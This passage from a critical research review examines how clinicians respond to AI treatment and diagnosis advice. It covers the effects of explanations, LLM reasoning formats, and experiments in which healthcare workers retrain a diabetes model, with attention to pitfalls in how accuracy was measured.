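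The researchers had made up the recommendations. Four of the six were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. They either stopped or asked for a senior opinion on 92%, which leaves about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations unchallenged. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones, so some of their caution was under-reliance.

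Junior doctors stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations than senior doctors, but they asked for a second opinion far more often (70% compared with 28%), which made up for the difference. In some of the unsafe cases, the "nurse" followed a script to argue against the doctor's decision up to three times, but this changed the doctor's mind only 5% of the time.

The experiment can't show how many unsafe doses the doctors would have caught without explanations, because every recommendation appeared beside four of them: a ranking of the five most important inputs, a predicted change in short-term mortality, a description of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, and three influential examples from the training data. The doctors had also just chosen their own doses, and a doctor can see that a recommendation is wildly different from the dose on paper without knowing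 the reason for it.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the 19 of 38 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked. The glasses recorded fixations, which are moments when the gaze rests on one spot. Doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommended dose. Doctors fixated on each type of explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

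Nagendran and colleagues say the study lacked the power to settle this point. The increase from 75 to 94, about a quarter, would matter if it were real, but 19 doctors are too few to confirm it or rule it out. The doctors also did not look more at the chart or the monitor after unsafe advice, so they do not seem to have gone back to the patient's data to find out what was wrong.

The doctors afterwards rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness. These ratings did not correlate with how much the doctors had looked at each type of explanation. In an earlier dosing experiment, the same research group also found that such ratings were a poor guide to behaviour.

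### Accepting part of a recommendation

Doctors can accept part of a treatment recommendation and reject the rest. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians think aloud while making decisions about four real sepsis patients. The advice came from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, a well-known research model that sorts patients into 750 groups by condition and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor for each group.

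The researchers chose cases in which the model disagreed with what most doctors had done. Clinicians saw the first patient without AI advice and the second with a recommendation in plain text. The third patient came with a recommendation and a SHAP chart, and the fourth with a recommendation and a chart of alternative treatments. The researchers randomly assigned the patients to these displays.

On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI's advice 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with text alone. Explanations also increased clinicians' confidence but did not measurably change how often they chose the treatment that the model recommended. Because everyone saw the displays in the same order, some of the increase in confidence may have come from getting used to the system.

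The recordings showed four patterns of behaviour. Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and some accepted at least part of it every time. Others considered each recommendation as a whole and accepted or rejected it. In the fourth pattern, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation, clinicians followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. For example, the model recommended more fluid and more vasopressor for a 39-year-old woman with diabetes and kidney disease. Most senior doctors who saw her case without AI advice gave only the fluid. A clinician who saw the advice and gave only the fluid would have followed half of it.

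Negotiation doesn't fit into the two-by-two table of reliance, and it could help or harm patients. The clinician may be removing the dangerous half of a recommendation. But the model estimated the value of the two drugs together, and nobody knows how well one works without the other.

The SHAP chart also gave clinicians little to check if they doubted the treatment. It showed which measurements had put the patient into one of the 750 groups, but not why patients in that group should get more vasopressor, which is what a doctor would ask.

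### More confidence without a clear gain in accuracy

Explanations were again associated with greater confidence in a study of AICare, a system that shows how a patient's predicted risk has changed over several visits. Clinicians can select a risk factor to see its history, compare the patient with others, and read a short summary written by a language model. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested the system with 16 clinicians in China. Nephrology clinicians predicted whether dialysis patients would die within a year, and obstetrics clinicians estimated the risk of premature birth. Each clinician assessed five cases with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the patient's record.

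Clinicians felt more confident and reported less mental effort with AICare, and both differences were statistically significant. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight clinicians at one hospital, where it rose from 62.5% to 72.5% (p = 0.62). Each clinician had five cases in each condition, so the total rose from 25 to 29 correct answers out of 40, which could easily be due to chance.

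Among those eight, the five senior clinicians improved from 56% to 80%, while the three juniors fell from 73% to 60%. Neither change was significant, and two cases account for the whole drop among the juniors. The difference may be worth testing again with more people, because screen recordings of 12 participants show that senior clinicians inspected individual points on the risk curve more than three times as often as juniors did, and moved more often between a patient's history and current results. Zhu and colleagues call this "adversarial verification", meaning that the experts were trying to prove the system wrong.

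AICare's explanations may well have encouraged this checking. But the study compared the whole system with no AI, so the predictions alone might have produced the same confidence.

### When the reasons are wrong

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that attached false explanations to the advice of a working model, whereas Jabbour's heat maps accurately explained a bad one. The model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Eight clinicians in China first chose doses for 40 cases alone, then with the model's dose, and then with its explanation as well. At least a week passed between rounds, and a panel of three specialists set the reference doses.

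Working alone, the clinicians missed the reference dose by 1.14 units on average. The error fell to 1.01 units when they saw the model's dose and to 0.89 units when they also saw explanations. The improvement from working alone to seeing both was statistically significant, but the extra benefit of the explanations was not. Average confidence rose at each step, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10.

For ten cases, the researchers then produced faulty explanations by shuffling the reasons and their contributions, so that a patient's weight might be given the contribution of a blood sugar reading. Specialists checked that the results made no medical sense, and the clinicians were not told about the change. The explanations became less helpful and in some cases harmful, with junior clinicians affected most.

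This result suggests that clinicians respond to the content of an explanation, which gives some support to the debugging argument. If they had ignored the reasons, shuffling them would have made no difference. The result also suggests that a poor explanation can make decent advice less useful.

How much it worsened the doses is less clear, because the researchers' measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence. If a doctor saw nonsense on the screen and sensibly became less confident, the score could count this as harm. The test also involved only eight people and ten cases.

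Another problem is that the researchers changed this study's genuine explanations to bring them closer to accepted medical knowledge, but didn't change the dosing model. They did this by adding rules after specialists had reviewed early versions of the explanations. The share of reasons that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3, and blood sugar after lunch had then risen. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the next recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. The revised explanation showed it raising the dose. If the dosing model really did lower the dose in response to the rise in blood sugar, the revision hid a fault that a doctor would want to find, as would any explanation made to always match medical knowledge.

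### Learning from patients' outcomes

If clinicians can't identify bad advice from the reasons given for it, they might still learn from what happens to their patients. Lee and See would call this trust based on performance. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors learn this way, using an invented disease and drug. An AI system had supposedly labelled each patient as highly or weakly sensitive to the drug, but the labels were meaningless. Doctors saw 60 patients one after another, decided whether to treat each one, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

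In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". Doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the doctors gave 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

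Acting on the label produced some apparent evidence for it. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, because more of them got a drug that worked. A doctor who compared the two groups would conclude that the AI was right. To discover the error, the doctor had to compare only the treated patients in each group.

In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. The correct rating for the drug was now 0, but they rated it 68 for the first group and 47 for the second. Treating 78% of a group of 30 leaves only about seven untreated patients, so the doctors had little chance to see how often patients recovered without the drug.

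Doctors know a lot about real diseases, but participants in these experiments had only the label and the outcomes to guide them. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the system may have been reasonable at first, especially as nobody told participants whether it had passed any tests. The final ratings are harder to defend because participants had seen 60 outcomes by then. The experiments included no explanations, so they don't show whether explanations would have helped. They do cast doubt on whether hospitals can rely on clinicians to notice from experience that a model is wrong, especially since outcomes on a real ward arrive days later and often reach a different doctor.

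### Language models as a different kind of adviser

Large language models can produce a diagnosis and a written argument for it instead of a probability. A doctor can check the medical claims in that argument, but the argument may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. Results from models that produce probabilities therefore may not apply to language models, or vice versa.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with scans, answering in their own words. One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, each in a different format. The standard format gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each. The third was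 a "chain of thought", which gave step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

| Format of the advice | Model's first answer correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

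The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. It helped more than the list of five diagnoses, which may have given the false impression that it covered every possibility. But radiologists who saw only a single diagnosis followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the full reasoning.

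The advantage over a single diagnosis must therefore have come mainly from other differences. The model was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists followed its correct answers slightly more often. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They point out that this removed the cases where the advice could make the most difference, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness. The study provides good evidence that format matters, but only weakly supports the idea that reasoning exposes errors. The model was right in 80% of the 20 cases, so the figure for step-by-step reasoning is based on four wrong diagnoses.

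Some newer systems can also show evidence from outside the model. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with and without tools such as literature search. In one case, a woman with asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the usual drug. With tools, it searched for guidance on asthma, found that adenosine could cause severe narrowing of the airways, and recommended verapamil, which was the reference answer. A doctor can look up the guideline that such a system cites, which is a firmer basis for trust than a plausible explanation alone.

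Three physicians reviewed 315 cases and preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84% of them. They ranked its final answer first in 49% of cases, compared with 32% for the version without tools and 19% for the older GPT-4o. Some of their top-ranked answers were wrong, which Yan and colleagues count as over-reliance. That label is a little harsh, because the physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even if all were wrong. They also judged the answers without making decisions about patients, so the study measures preference more than reliance.

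### Why the results differ

Findings on explanations are also mixed in the wider research. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies that each included at least 30 clinicians. Of the 13 that tested whether explanations changed performance, five found an improvement, six found no difference and two found a decline. Of ten studies that examined attitudes, four found that explanations increased trust or similar attitudes, three found a decrease and three found no effect.

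Jackson and colleagues explain this using the idea of appropriate trust. Explanations often make clinicians more willing to accept advice, and whether this helps depends on how good the advice is compared with the clinician's own judgment. In two of the studies, explanations led clinicians to accept correct advice more often, and accuracy rose. In three, explanations made wrong advice more convincing and therefore more damaging.

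An invented example shows how one explanation could do both. A doctor and a model disagree on 100 yes-or-no decisions, so exactly one of them is right each time. An explanation raises the share of the model's advice that the doctor accepts from 40% to 60%, whether that advice is right or wrong.

If the model is right in 70 of the 100 cases, the doctor's correct decisions rise from 46 to 54. If it is right in only 30, they fall from 54 to 46. Either way, the doctor has become no better at telling good advice from bad. Yet researchers would report that explanations work if they tested a strong model, and that they do harm if they tested a weak one.

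In most studies that compared experts with beginners, experts trusted AI less or found it less helpful. Two studies found that experts were also less likely to follow incorrect advice. They miss some good advice this way, but they have less to gain from it. The quality of the model matters more for beginners, which fits the finding that faulty insulin explanations did more harm to junior clinicians.

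This account explains past results convincingly, but it is less useful to a hospital choosing a display because it doesn't predict which explanations will help clinicians separate right advice from wrong. Two studies in the review did find that explanations lowered trust when they accompanied incorrect advice, as the debugging argument predicts. So the effect is possible, but nobody has shown how to produce it reliably.

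### What vignettes and simulations cannot show

To study how clinicians respond to wrong advice, experimenters have to include plenty of it. Half of the AI predictions in Jabbour's experiment came from biased models, and a third of the recommendations at Imperial were unsafe. Such frequent errors give doctors good reason to stay alert. An hour-long experiment can't show whether they would stop checking after following a model safely for six months. Only one of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed followed clinicians' use of AI over time.

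Participants also had more time than many clinicians do. The Imperial doctors worked without time pressure, on one patient at a time. In one study in the review, a time limit made clinicians less accurate on their own, and they compensated by relying on the AI. This helps if the AI is right, but hurried clinicians are also unlikely to study an explanation closely.

Experiments can also make clinicians look worse at catching errors than they are. A clinician reading a vignette can't return to the bedside, repeat a blood test or wait an hour to see whether the patient improves. These are ordinary ways to catch an error, and they don't require an explanation from the model.

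Most of the tasks also differed from those that hospital risk models perform. Of the 45 studies, 36 concerned diagnosis and 29 used images or video. Only three concerned triage or risk assessment, the closest match to a sepsis or deterioration alert. A radiologist can compare a diagnosis with the scan, but a nurse can't check a predicted risk of sepsis in the same way.

Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. The others measured what clinicians said they would diagnose or prescribe, so they can't show whether explanations made patients safer.

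## Experiments that let people adjust a model

Some experiments let people change a model's prediction, or the model itself, instead of only explaining the prediction to them. The hope that this control makes people more willing to use a model comes largely from forecasting research with participants who were not clinicians.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict real high-school students' percentile ranks on a standardised maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could also use a statistical model based on the same facts. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a bonus for accurate forecasts.

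In the first experiment, 288 people each made forecasts for 20 students. Most had to decide in advance whether to rely on the model or on themselves for the whole set. Of those who would have had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts.

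The second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control people needed over a model's forecasts before they would choose to use it. When participants couldn't change the forecasts, 47% chose the model. When they could change them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%, so lowering the limit from 10 percentiles to 2 made almost no difference. Even participants with the 2-percentile limit didn't use all of it, and moved forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average.

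A third experiment, with 818 people, tested what people do after seeing a model make mistakes, which is when they usually abandon it. Participants made ten forecasts by a method the researchers assigned, learned how far off their forecasts were, and then chose a method for ten more.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
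| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts alone | 24.5 |

People chose these methods themselves, so the four groups may have differed in skill. But the researchers randomly offered people either limited or free adjustment, and those offered the limited option made smaller errors.

The difference between 17.9 and 18.2 could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that people's adjustments improved on the model. Limited control seems to have worked by keeping people close to a model that predicted better than they did.

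### Small adjustments and clinical decisions

Suppose a hospital let doctors move the invented patient's 38% risk of an event up or down by up to two points. The adjusted risk would be between 36% and 40%, still far above the alert threshold of 25%. If doctors reacted as these participants did, they would be more willing to use the model, even though their adjustments could not have prevented this alert.

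A hospital could also win acceptance for a poor model by letting clinicians adjust it. In the forecasting experiments, greater use of the model reduced errors because the model was better than the people using it. If a model were worse than its users, letting them adjust it would probably increase errors, because they would use it more.

A tight limit also restricts clinicians who have good reason to disagree with the model. A doctor who knows that a recent seizure raised the patient's lactate may want to lower the risk estimate by more than 13 points, to below 25%. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments can improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the model lacks. Clinicians often have such information, which the participants in their experiments lacked.

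People seem more willing to commit to imperfect advice of any kind, not just a model's, if they can alter it a little. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, some could use another person's forecasts instead of an algorithm's. Letting people change the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who used the other person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who used the algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

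Cai and colleagues applied a similar idea to medicine in 2019, with an image-search tool that let pathologists refine the results. Refining a search or adjusting a forecast changes the output for the current case, whereas model steering changes the output for every later patient.

### A diabetes model that clinicians can retrain

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, with colleagues in Scotland and Slovenia, built a system that lets healthcare workers adjust a diabetes model. *EXMOS* describes the first version tested. Its model classified patients as diabetic or not using a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

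The training data came from a public dataset of 768 women of the Pima people, a Native American group. It records each woman's blood glucose, insulin, blood pressure, body mass index, skinfold thickness, age, number of pregnancies and score for family history of diabetes. The researchers chose this dataset partly for its faults. It has many more women without diabetes than with it, some extreme values, and a suspicious number of zeros, which are possible for number of pregnancies but not for body mass index.

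The system's dashboard combines two kinds of explanation. Data-centric explanations show how each variable is distributed, point out extreme or unbalanced values, and give the whole dataset a quality score. Model-centric explanations rank the variables by SHAP importance and list simple rules that approximate the model's behaviour. Neither kind explains the prediction for a single patient.

After studying the dashboard, a user can change the training data by hand in two ways. They can drop a variable, or they can set upper and lower limits on it. If a nurse thinks diastolic blood pressure is unimportant for predicting diabetes and switches it off, the retrained model will not use it for any patient. Setting an upper limit of 80 on age removes all patients over 80 from the training data, so the model can't learn from them.

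The system also offers automated corrections. It lists problems such as outliers, duplicate records, variables that largely repeat one another, and unequal numbers of patients with and without diabetes. For each problem, it shows the estimated effect on data quality and what the data would look like after the repair. The user selects which problems to fix, and the software corrects them. After either kind of change, the system retrains the model, updates the explanations and shows the change in accuracy.

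*An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* covers three studies of this system. The first two, with 70 and 30 people, compared types of explanation. The third, with 74 people, compared manual control with automated correction.

### Explaining the data, the model or both

In the first study, 70 healthcare workers and trainees had 15 minutes to make the diabetes model as accurate as they could. All participants could use manual controls and automated corrections. One group saw a dashboard with data-centric explanations, another saw one with model-centric explanations, and a third saw one with both.

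In the third group, which saw both kinds of explanation, 16 of 18 people (about 89%) raised the model's accuracy, compared with 59% of those who saw only data-centric explanations and 40% of those who saw only model-centric ones. The third group's final accuracy scores were also significantly higher than those of either other group. The difference between the other two groups could have been due to chance.

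*EXMOS* reports 25 people in the data-centric group and 27 in the model-centric group. But 59% fits a group of 27 and 40% fits a group of 25, so either the group sizes or the percentages are probably swapped.

A bigger concern is that exclusions may have skewed the results. The researchers recruited 92 people, assigned them to dashboards at random, and excluded 22 who left questions unanswered or tasks incomplete. If the three groups each started with about 31 people, the group with both kinds of explanation lost about 13 and the others lost about four and six. People in that group also reported a significantly heavier workload. The 18 who remained may therefore have been unusually persistent, which could account for some of their success.

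Reported trust and understanding did not differ significantly between the three groups. Every group saw explanations, so the study can't show how well people would have adjusted the model with only the controls and an accuracy figure.

The second study, based on interviews with 30 other healthcare workers, suggests why the model-centric dashboard was less useful. More than half said that model-centric explanations were not enough on their own. A nurse learns little new from a ranking that puts glucose first, and can't see from it that some of the recorded values are impossible. One participant saw the accuracy rise after a change but could not tell why. But the charts of the data led another to suspect that the many zeros came from a system fault rather than from the patients.

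This use of explanations differs from the one tested on doctors with a single case, because people were looking for faults in a dataset and had time to try repairs and see the effect. The result gives some support to the debugging argument for developing a model, but not for making decisions at the bedside.

### Manual control against automated correction

In all three groups of the first study, manual changes succeeded more often than automated ones. But participants chose which method to use, so they may have used the two in different circumstances. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) instead assigned participants at random, giving 37 only the manual controls and 37 only the automated corrections. The 74 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, were doctors, nurses, paramedics and other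 healthcare workers, some still in training.

All participants saw the full dashboard and watched tutorial videos. They answered questions about their trust and understanding, then had 10 minutes to change the training data and retrain the model as often as they liked. Afterwards, they answered the questions again. The dataset was the same as before, but this version used LightGBM, another method that combines many decision trees.

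| Result | Manual control | Automated correction |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who raised the model's accuracy | 84% | 67% |
| Share of attempted changes that raised accuracy | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Change in trust | No significant change | No significant change |

The first row amounts to 31 people against about 25, a difference that could arise by chance. The final accuracy scores are stronger evidence (p < .001). If we pick one person from each group at random, the one with manual control has the more accurate model about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Manual control took many more clicks, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they retrained the model. The paper's text doesn't give the average gain in accuracy, which would be more useful for judging whether the difference matters.

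Manual control did not produce more trust. Trust changed by about the same amount in both groups (p = .896) and did not rise significantly in either group between the two questionnaires. People who achieved higher accuracy did not report significantly more trust either. With only 74 participants, the study could have missed a small effect, but it gives no support to the idea that clinicians will trust a model more because they helped to shape it.

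The forecasting experiments don't contradict this, because Dietvorst and colleagues mainly measured whether people chose to use the model, which is closer to reliance than to trust. Their participants also changed individual forecasts, while the healthcare workers changed training data and never had to decide whether to follow a prediction.

Some participants worried about having direct control. One wrote, "There is too much risk involved when dealing with medical data directly." In the earlier interviews, six of the ten people who saw only model-centric explanations also feared that wrong changes would lead to poor predictions. Several interviewees wanted colleagues to review changes before they took effect.

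Bhattacharya and colleagues also warn that people who only partly understand the system can damage the training data, and that experts with direct control may introduce their own biases. For example, a doctor who wrongly believes that a disease is rare in young people might remove young patients who have it from the data as outliers, and the model would then learn the doctor's belief.

They also warn of overfitting, which happens when a model matches the peculiarities of one dataset so closely that it does worse on new patients. They warn of deliberate manipulation too. Someone who wanted fewer sepsis alerts could remove septic patients with high lactate from the training data, and the retrained model might then give lactate too little weight for everyone. They recommend oversight by both clinicians and AI specialists, thorough testing on representative data before wide use, and a way to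 track and reverse changes.

### Higher accuracy without better predictions

In these studies, success meant a higher accuracy figure on the screen. How much that figure is worth depends on which patients it covers.

Developers normally set aside some patients as a test set and train the model on the rest. The accuracy displayed in *EXMOS* was measured on such a test set and started at 80%. Users could filter the training data, but neither the paper nor the 2025 comparison specifies whether the same filters also removed patients from the test set. The system's public code should show whether they did, but until someone checks it, the gains in accuracy are hard to interpret.

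Suppose, for example, that a test set has 200 patients, of whom 150 are easy to classify and 50 are hard, perhaps because they have several illnesses at once. A user then sets a limit that excludes the hard patients and retrains the model. The new model does slightly worse on such patients because it had none to learn from.

| Patients | Number | Correct before the change | Correct after the change |
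|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 150 | 135 | 135 |
| Hard | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| All | 200 | 160 (80%) | 155 (77.5%) |

If the limit also removes the hard patients from the test set, the screen will show 135 correct out of 150, or 90%. The user will see a gain of ten percentage points from a change that made the model worse. The model will still make predictions for the hard patients who come to the hospital.

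If the test set stays intact, the screen will show 77.5% and the user will know to undo the change. An intact test set would also make a rise in accuracy much stronger evidence that the model has improved.

Filtering out impossible values, such as a body mass index of zero, seems safer than filtering out difficult patients, but it can also make a model look better than it is. A zero may mean that nobody took the measurement, and patients with missing measurements will also turn up in practice.

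Even with an intact test set, choosing the best of several attempts can also make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. Participants could retrain the model several times and see its accuracy after each attempt. In *EXMOS*, they were supposed to finish with the settings that had given the highest accuracy. If each change to the training data were equally likely to raise or lower the test score by luck, someone who made three independent attempts and kept the best one would beat the original score 87.5% of the time without improving the model.

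Luck probably doesn't explain all of the gain. In the 2025 comparison, 71% of manual changes raised accuracy, compared with 51% of automated corrections. But manual control also gives people far more combinations to try, and so more chances to find one that happens to suit the test patients. A second test set that nobody looks at until the adjustments are finished would show how much of the gain was real.

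The gains may also have been very small. If the researchers tested the model on a fifth of the 768 women, or about 154 patients, one more correct prediction would have raised accuracy by about 0.65 percentage points, enough to count as improving the model.

Accuracy is also a poor goal for a model meant to find people with a disease, because it gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 35 have diabetes. One model finds 20 of them and wrongly flags 5 healthy people, so its accuracy is 80%. After an automated correction for the imbalance between the two groups, the model finds 28 of the 35 but wrongly flags 15 healthy people. Its accuracy falls to 78%, although it finds eight more people with diabetes.

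A clinic might well prefer the second model, yet the experiment would record the correction as a failure. If participants chose corrections like this one, that could explain some of the apparent advantage of manual control. Reporting missed cases and false alarms separately would show whether this happened.

The data also cover only women from a single population, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence of how the model would perform for men or for patients elsewhere. In the 2025 comparison, 60 of the 74 participants were in their twenties, as were most of the 70 in the earlier study. Nobody used a retrained model to make a decision about a patient. The experiments show that healthcare workers can raise a model's score within minutes, but not that their changes are safe.

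### Adding patients instead of removing them

A later system from the same group adds artificial patients to the training data instead of filtering out real ones. Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025) used it in *Explanatory Debiasing* to address representation bias, which arises when the training data contain too few patients of some kind for the model to learn about them properly.

They measured this bias partly with a representation rate, which is the size of a group divided by the size of the largest group for the same variable. In their example, a dataset has 500 patients with a mild form of a disease, 150 with a moderate form and 250 with a severe form, so the moderate group's rate is 150 / 500, or 0.3. They also set a minimum number of patients for each group, and used the term "coverage" for a dataset's success in meeting it.

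The test of the system used a public diabetes dataset with 4,303 records and 17 variables. Users first looked for small groups and checked how well the model performed on each. They then asked the software to create artificial records for the groups they chose. It did this with two neural networks, one that produces records and one trained to distinguish them from real ones.

Such records can be medically odd. One participant found some that combined a very low body mass index with very high blood pressure. Before retraining the model, users could therefore filter, correct or delete the artificial records, and see how the model's prediction changed when they edited a value. The software warned them if they asked for far more records than a small group could support. Just before retraining, it also warned them that their choices might have introduced bias. Users could go ahead despite either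 warning.

The most important safeguard is a final test on separate, untouched data. The design guidelines call for this test and allow artificial records only in the training data. This rules out the trick in the invented example, where the hard patients are removed from the test. It doesn't fully solve the problem of repeated attempts, though, because people who see the test score after each retraining can still use it to guide their choices, even if nobody has edited the test set.

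The 35 healthcare workers in the experiment had up to 30 minutes to adjust a model that started with an accuracy of 93%. Twenty-four of them raised its accuracy, by 2.1% on average, and none lowered it. An automated search without any expert reached 93.8%, and the participants did slightly better on average.

Which values people edited seems to have mattered more than how many edits they made. People who raised accuracy made about as many edits as those who didn't, but they corrected diagnostic measurements considerably more often. This fits the idea that medical knowledge helped, since these are the values a healthcare worker is best placed to judge.

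Representation rates and coverage also improved for 31 of the 35 participants, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because adding artificial patients can raise a group's rate without providing any new information about real ones. In the example with three forms of a disease, adding 350 artificial patients to the moderate group would raise its rate from 0.3 to 1.0. It matters more whether the model became more accurate for real patients in the small groups, but the reported results include only its overall accuracy.

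Having few real patients also limits how many realistic artificial records can be created. When participants asked for more artificial records than there were real ones to learn from, the new records contained many outliers and abnormal values, and the original model did worse on them. Some participants created more than 50,000 records, or over 11 for every real patient in the dataset, which is too many to check by hand in half an hour.

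Surprisingly, the experts' corrections lowered the dataset's quality score. The corrected data contained fewer outliers, but the variables were more strongly correlated, which lowers the score. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that the experts had restored relationships that exist in real patients, such as the link between body weight and blood pressure.

That may be right, but experts could also make such links too strong. Some thin people have high blood pressure, and a model trained without them may make poor predictions for them. The experts were editing artificial records, though, so the real patients who don't fit the pattern stayed in the data.

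The quality score is a doubtful basis for trust. If the explanation for its fall is correct, the score can drop when the data become more realistic. In the comparison of manual and automated steering, however, one participant said that a good score made the predictions more trustworthy.

Trust rose by about 7% in this experiment, unlike in the comparison of manual and automated control. The experiment had no comparison group, so the increase may have come from the explanations, practice with the system, or seeing the accuracy go up. The increase was clear only among participants who understood representation bias well, and the least experienced participants showed no sign of it.

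Clinicians can also review candidate predictors before a model is used, as in HACHI, a method published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. A reviewer could, for instance, reject a priest's visit as a predictor of death without removing any patients from the data. Reviewers can approve a predictor that sounds sensible but fails in a new hospital, so the model still needs to be tested on patients whose data were not used to build it.

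## What clinicians say in interviews and surveys

When asked what they would need before relying on a model, clinicians often mention an explanation of its output and the power to overrule it. However, the healthcare workers who retrained a diabetes model by hand reported no more trust in it afterwards.

For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, and interviewed 11, six of them nurses. Most of those surveyed worked in intensive care and emergency departments. All 57 called transparency important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding AI outputs increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

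Darla and colleagues take the 32-percentage-point gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency rather than on assumed reliability. That seems too much to conclude from two separate questions. A nurse who doubts that AI is reliable can still agree that understanding it would help, and the survey did not ask whether an explanation would make up for the doubt. The 79% is also based on clinicians' opinions about their own trust, and only 22 of the 57 had used AI in clinical practice.

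It is also unclear what they meant by "understanding". In the interviews, participants compared mock alerts that suggested a different intravenous fluid for infected patients whom an algorithm had judged likely to benefit. Seven of the 11 preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the study behind the advice. Such a link offers evidence that the treatment works, whereas a SHAP chart shows which inputs produced a score, and a doctor could easily want the first without needing the second. Eight of the 11 also preferred an alert that did not mention AI, which is surprising if they wanted openness about the system. These preferences are only a rough guide, because each pair of alerts differed in several ways.

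Participants were firmer about control. A nurse practitioner said of any supportive tool that "you should be able to override the tool's recommendation", and ten of the 11 participants preferred an opt-in alert to an opt-out one. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 16 interview and focus-group studies, five of which recorded views about professional autonomy. Some hospital staff in those studies also wanted to override advice they thought inaccurate, and others feared that regulators would use these systems to standardise care even where a clinician disagreed. These findings don't show that clinicians would override the right predictions, and research comparing clinicians with statistical rules gives some reason to doubt that they would.

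Trust also depended on how sick the patient was. At Emory, 75% of respondents said they would trust AI for a stable ward patient, 47% for a deteriorating one, and 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care. This is a problem for models of sepsis and deterioration, which are meant to identify the patients for whom trust is lower. But five of the interviewees, who also worked through a case of septic shock, were more open to AI for hard decisions, such as choosing a vasopressor, than for routine ones, such as the first fluids. Routine steps usually have a protocol already, so a model adds little. These clinicians may therefore not want to exclude AI entirely from the care of seriously ill patients.

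Some of the doubts were about the data much more than the model. "You never know who put the original information in," said one Emory nurse, and an emergency physician complained about the amount of garbage in recorded vital signs. A record of who entered each value, and when, might settle these doubts, but a list of the model's reasons would not.

### What moves a trust rating

Clinicians asked directly what matters to them may say what they think ought to matter. In a vignette survey, which is less direct, respondents read short descriptions of an invented tool and rate how much they would trust it. Researchers vary the descriptions to see which features shift the ratings. They often report a coefficient for each feature, which is the change in the average rating that goes with a change in that feature while the others stay the same.

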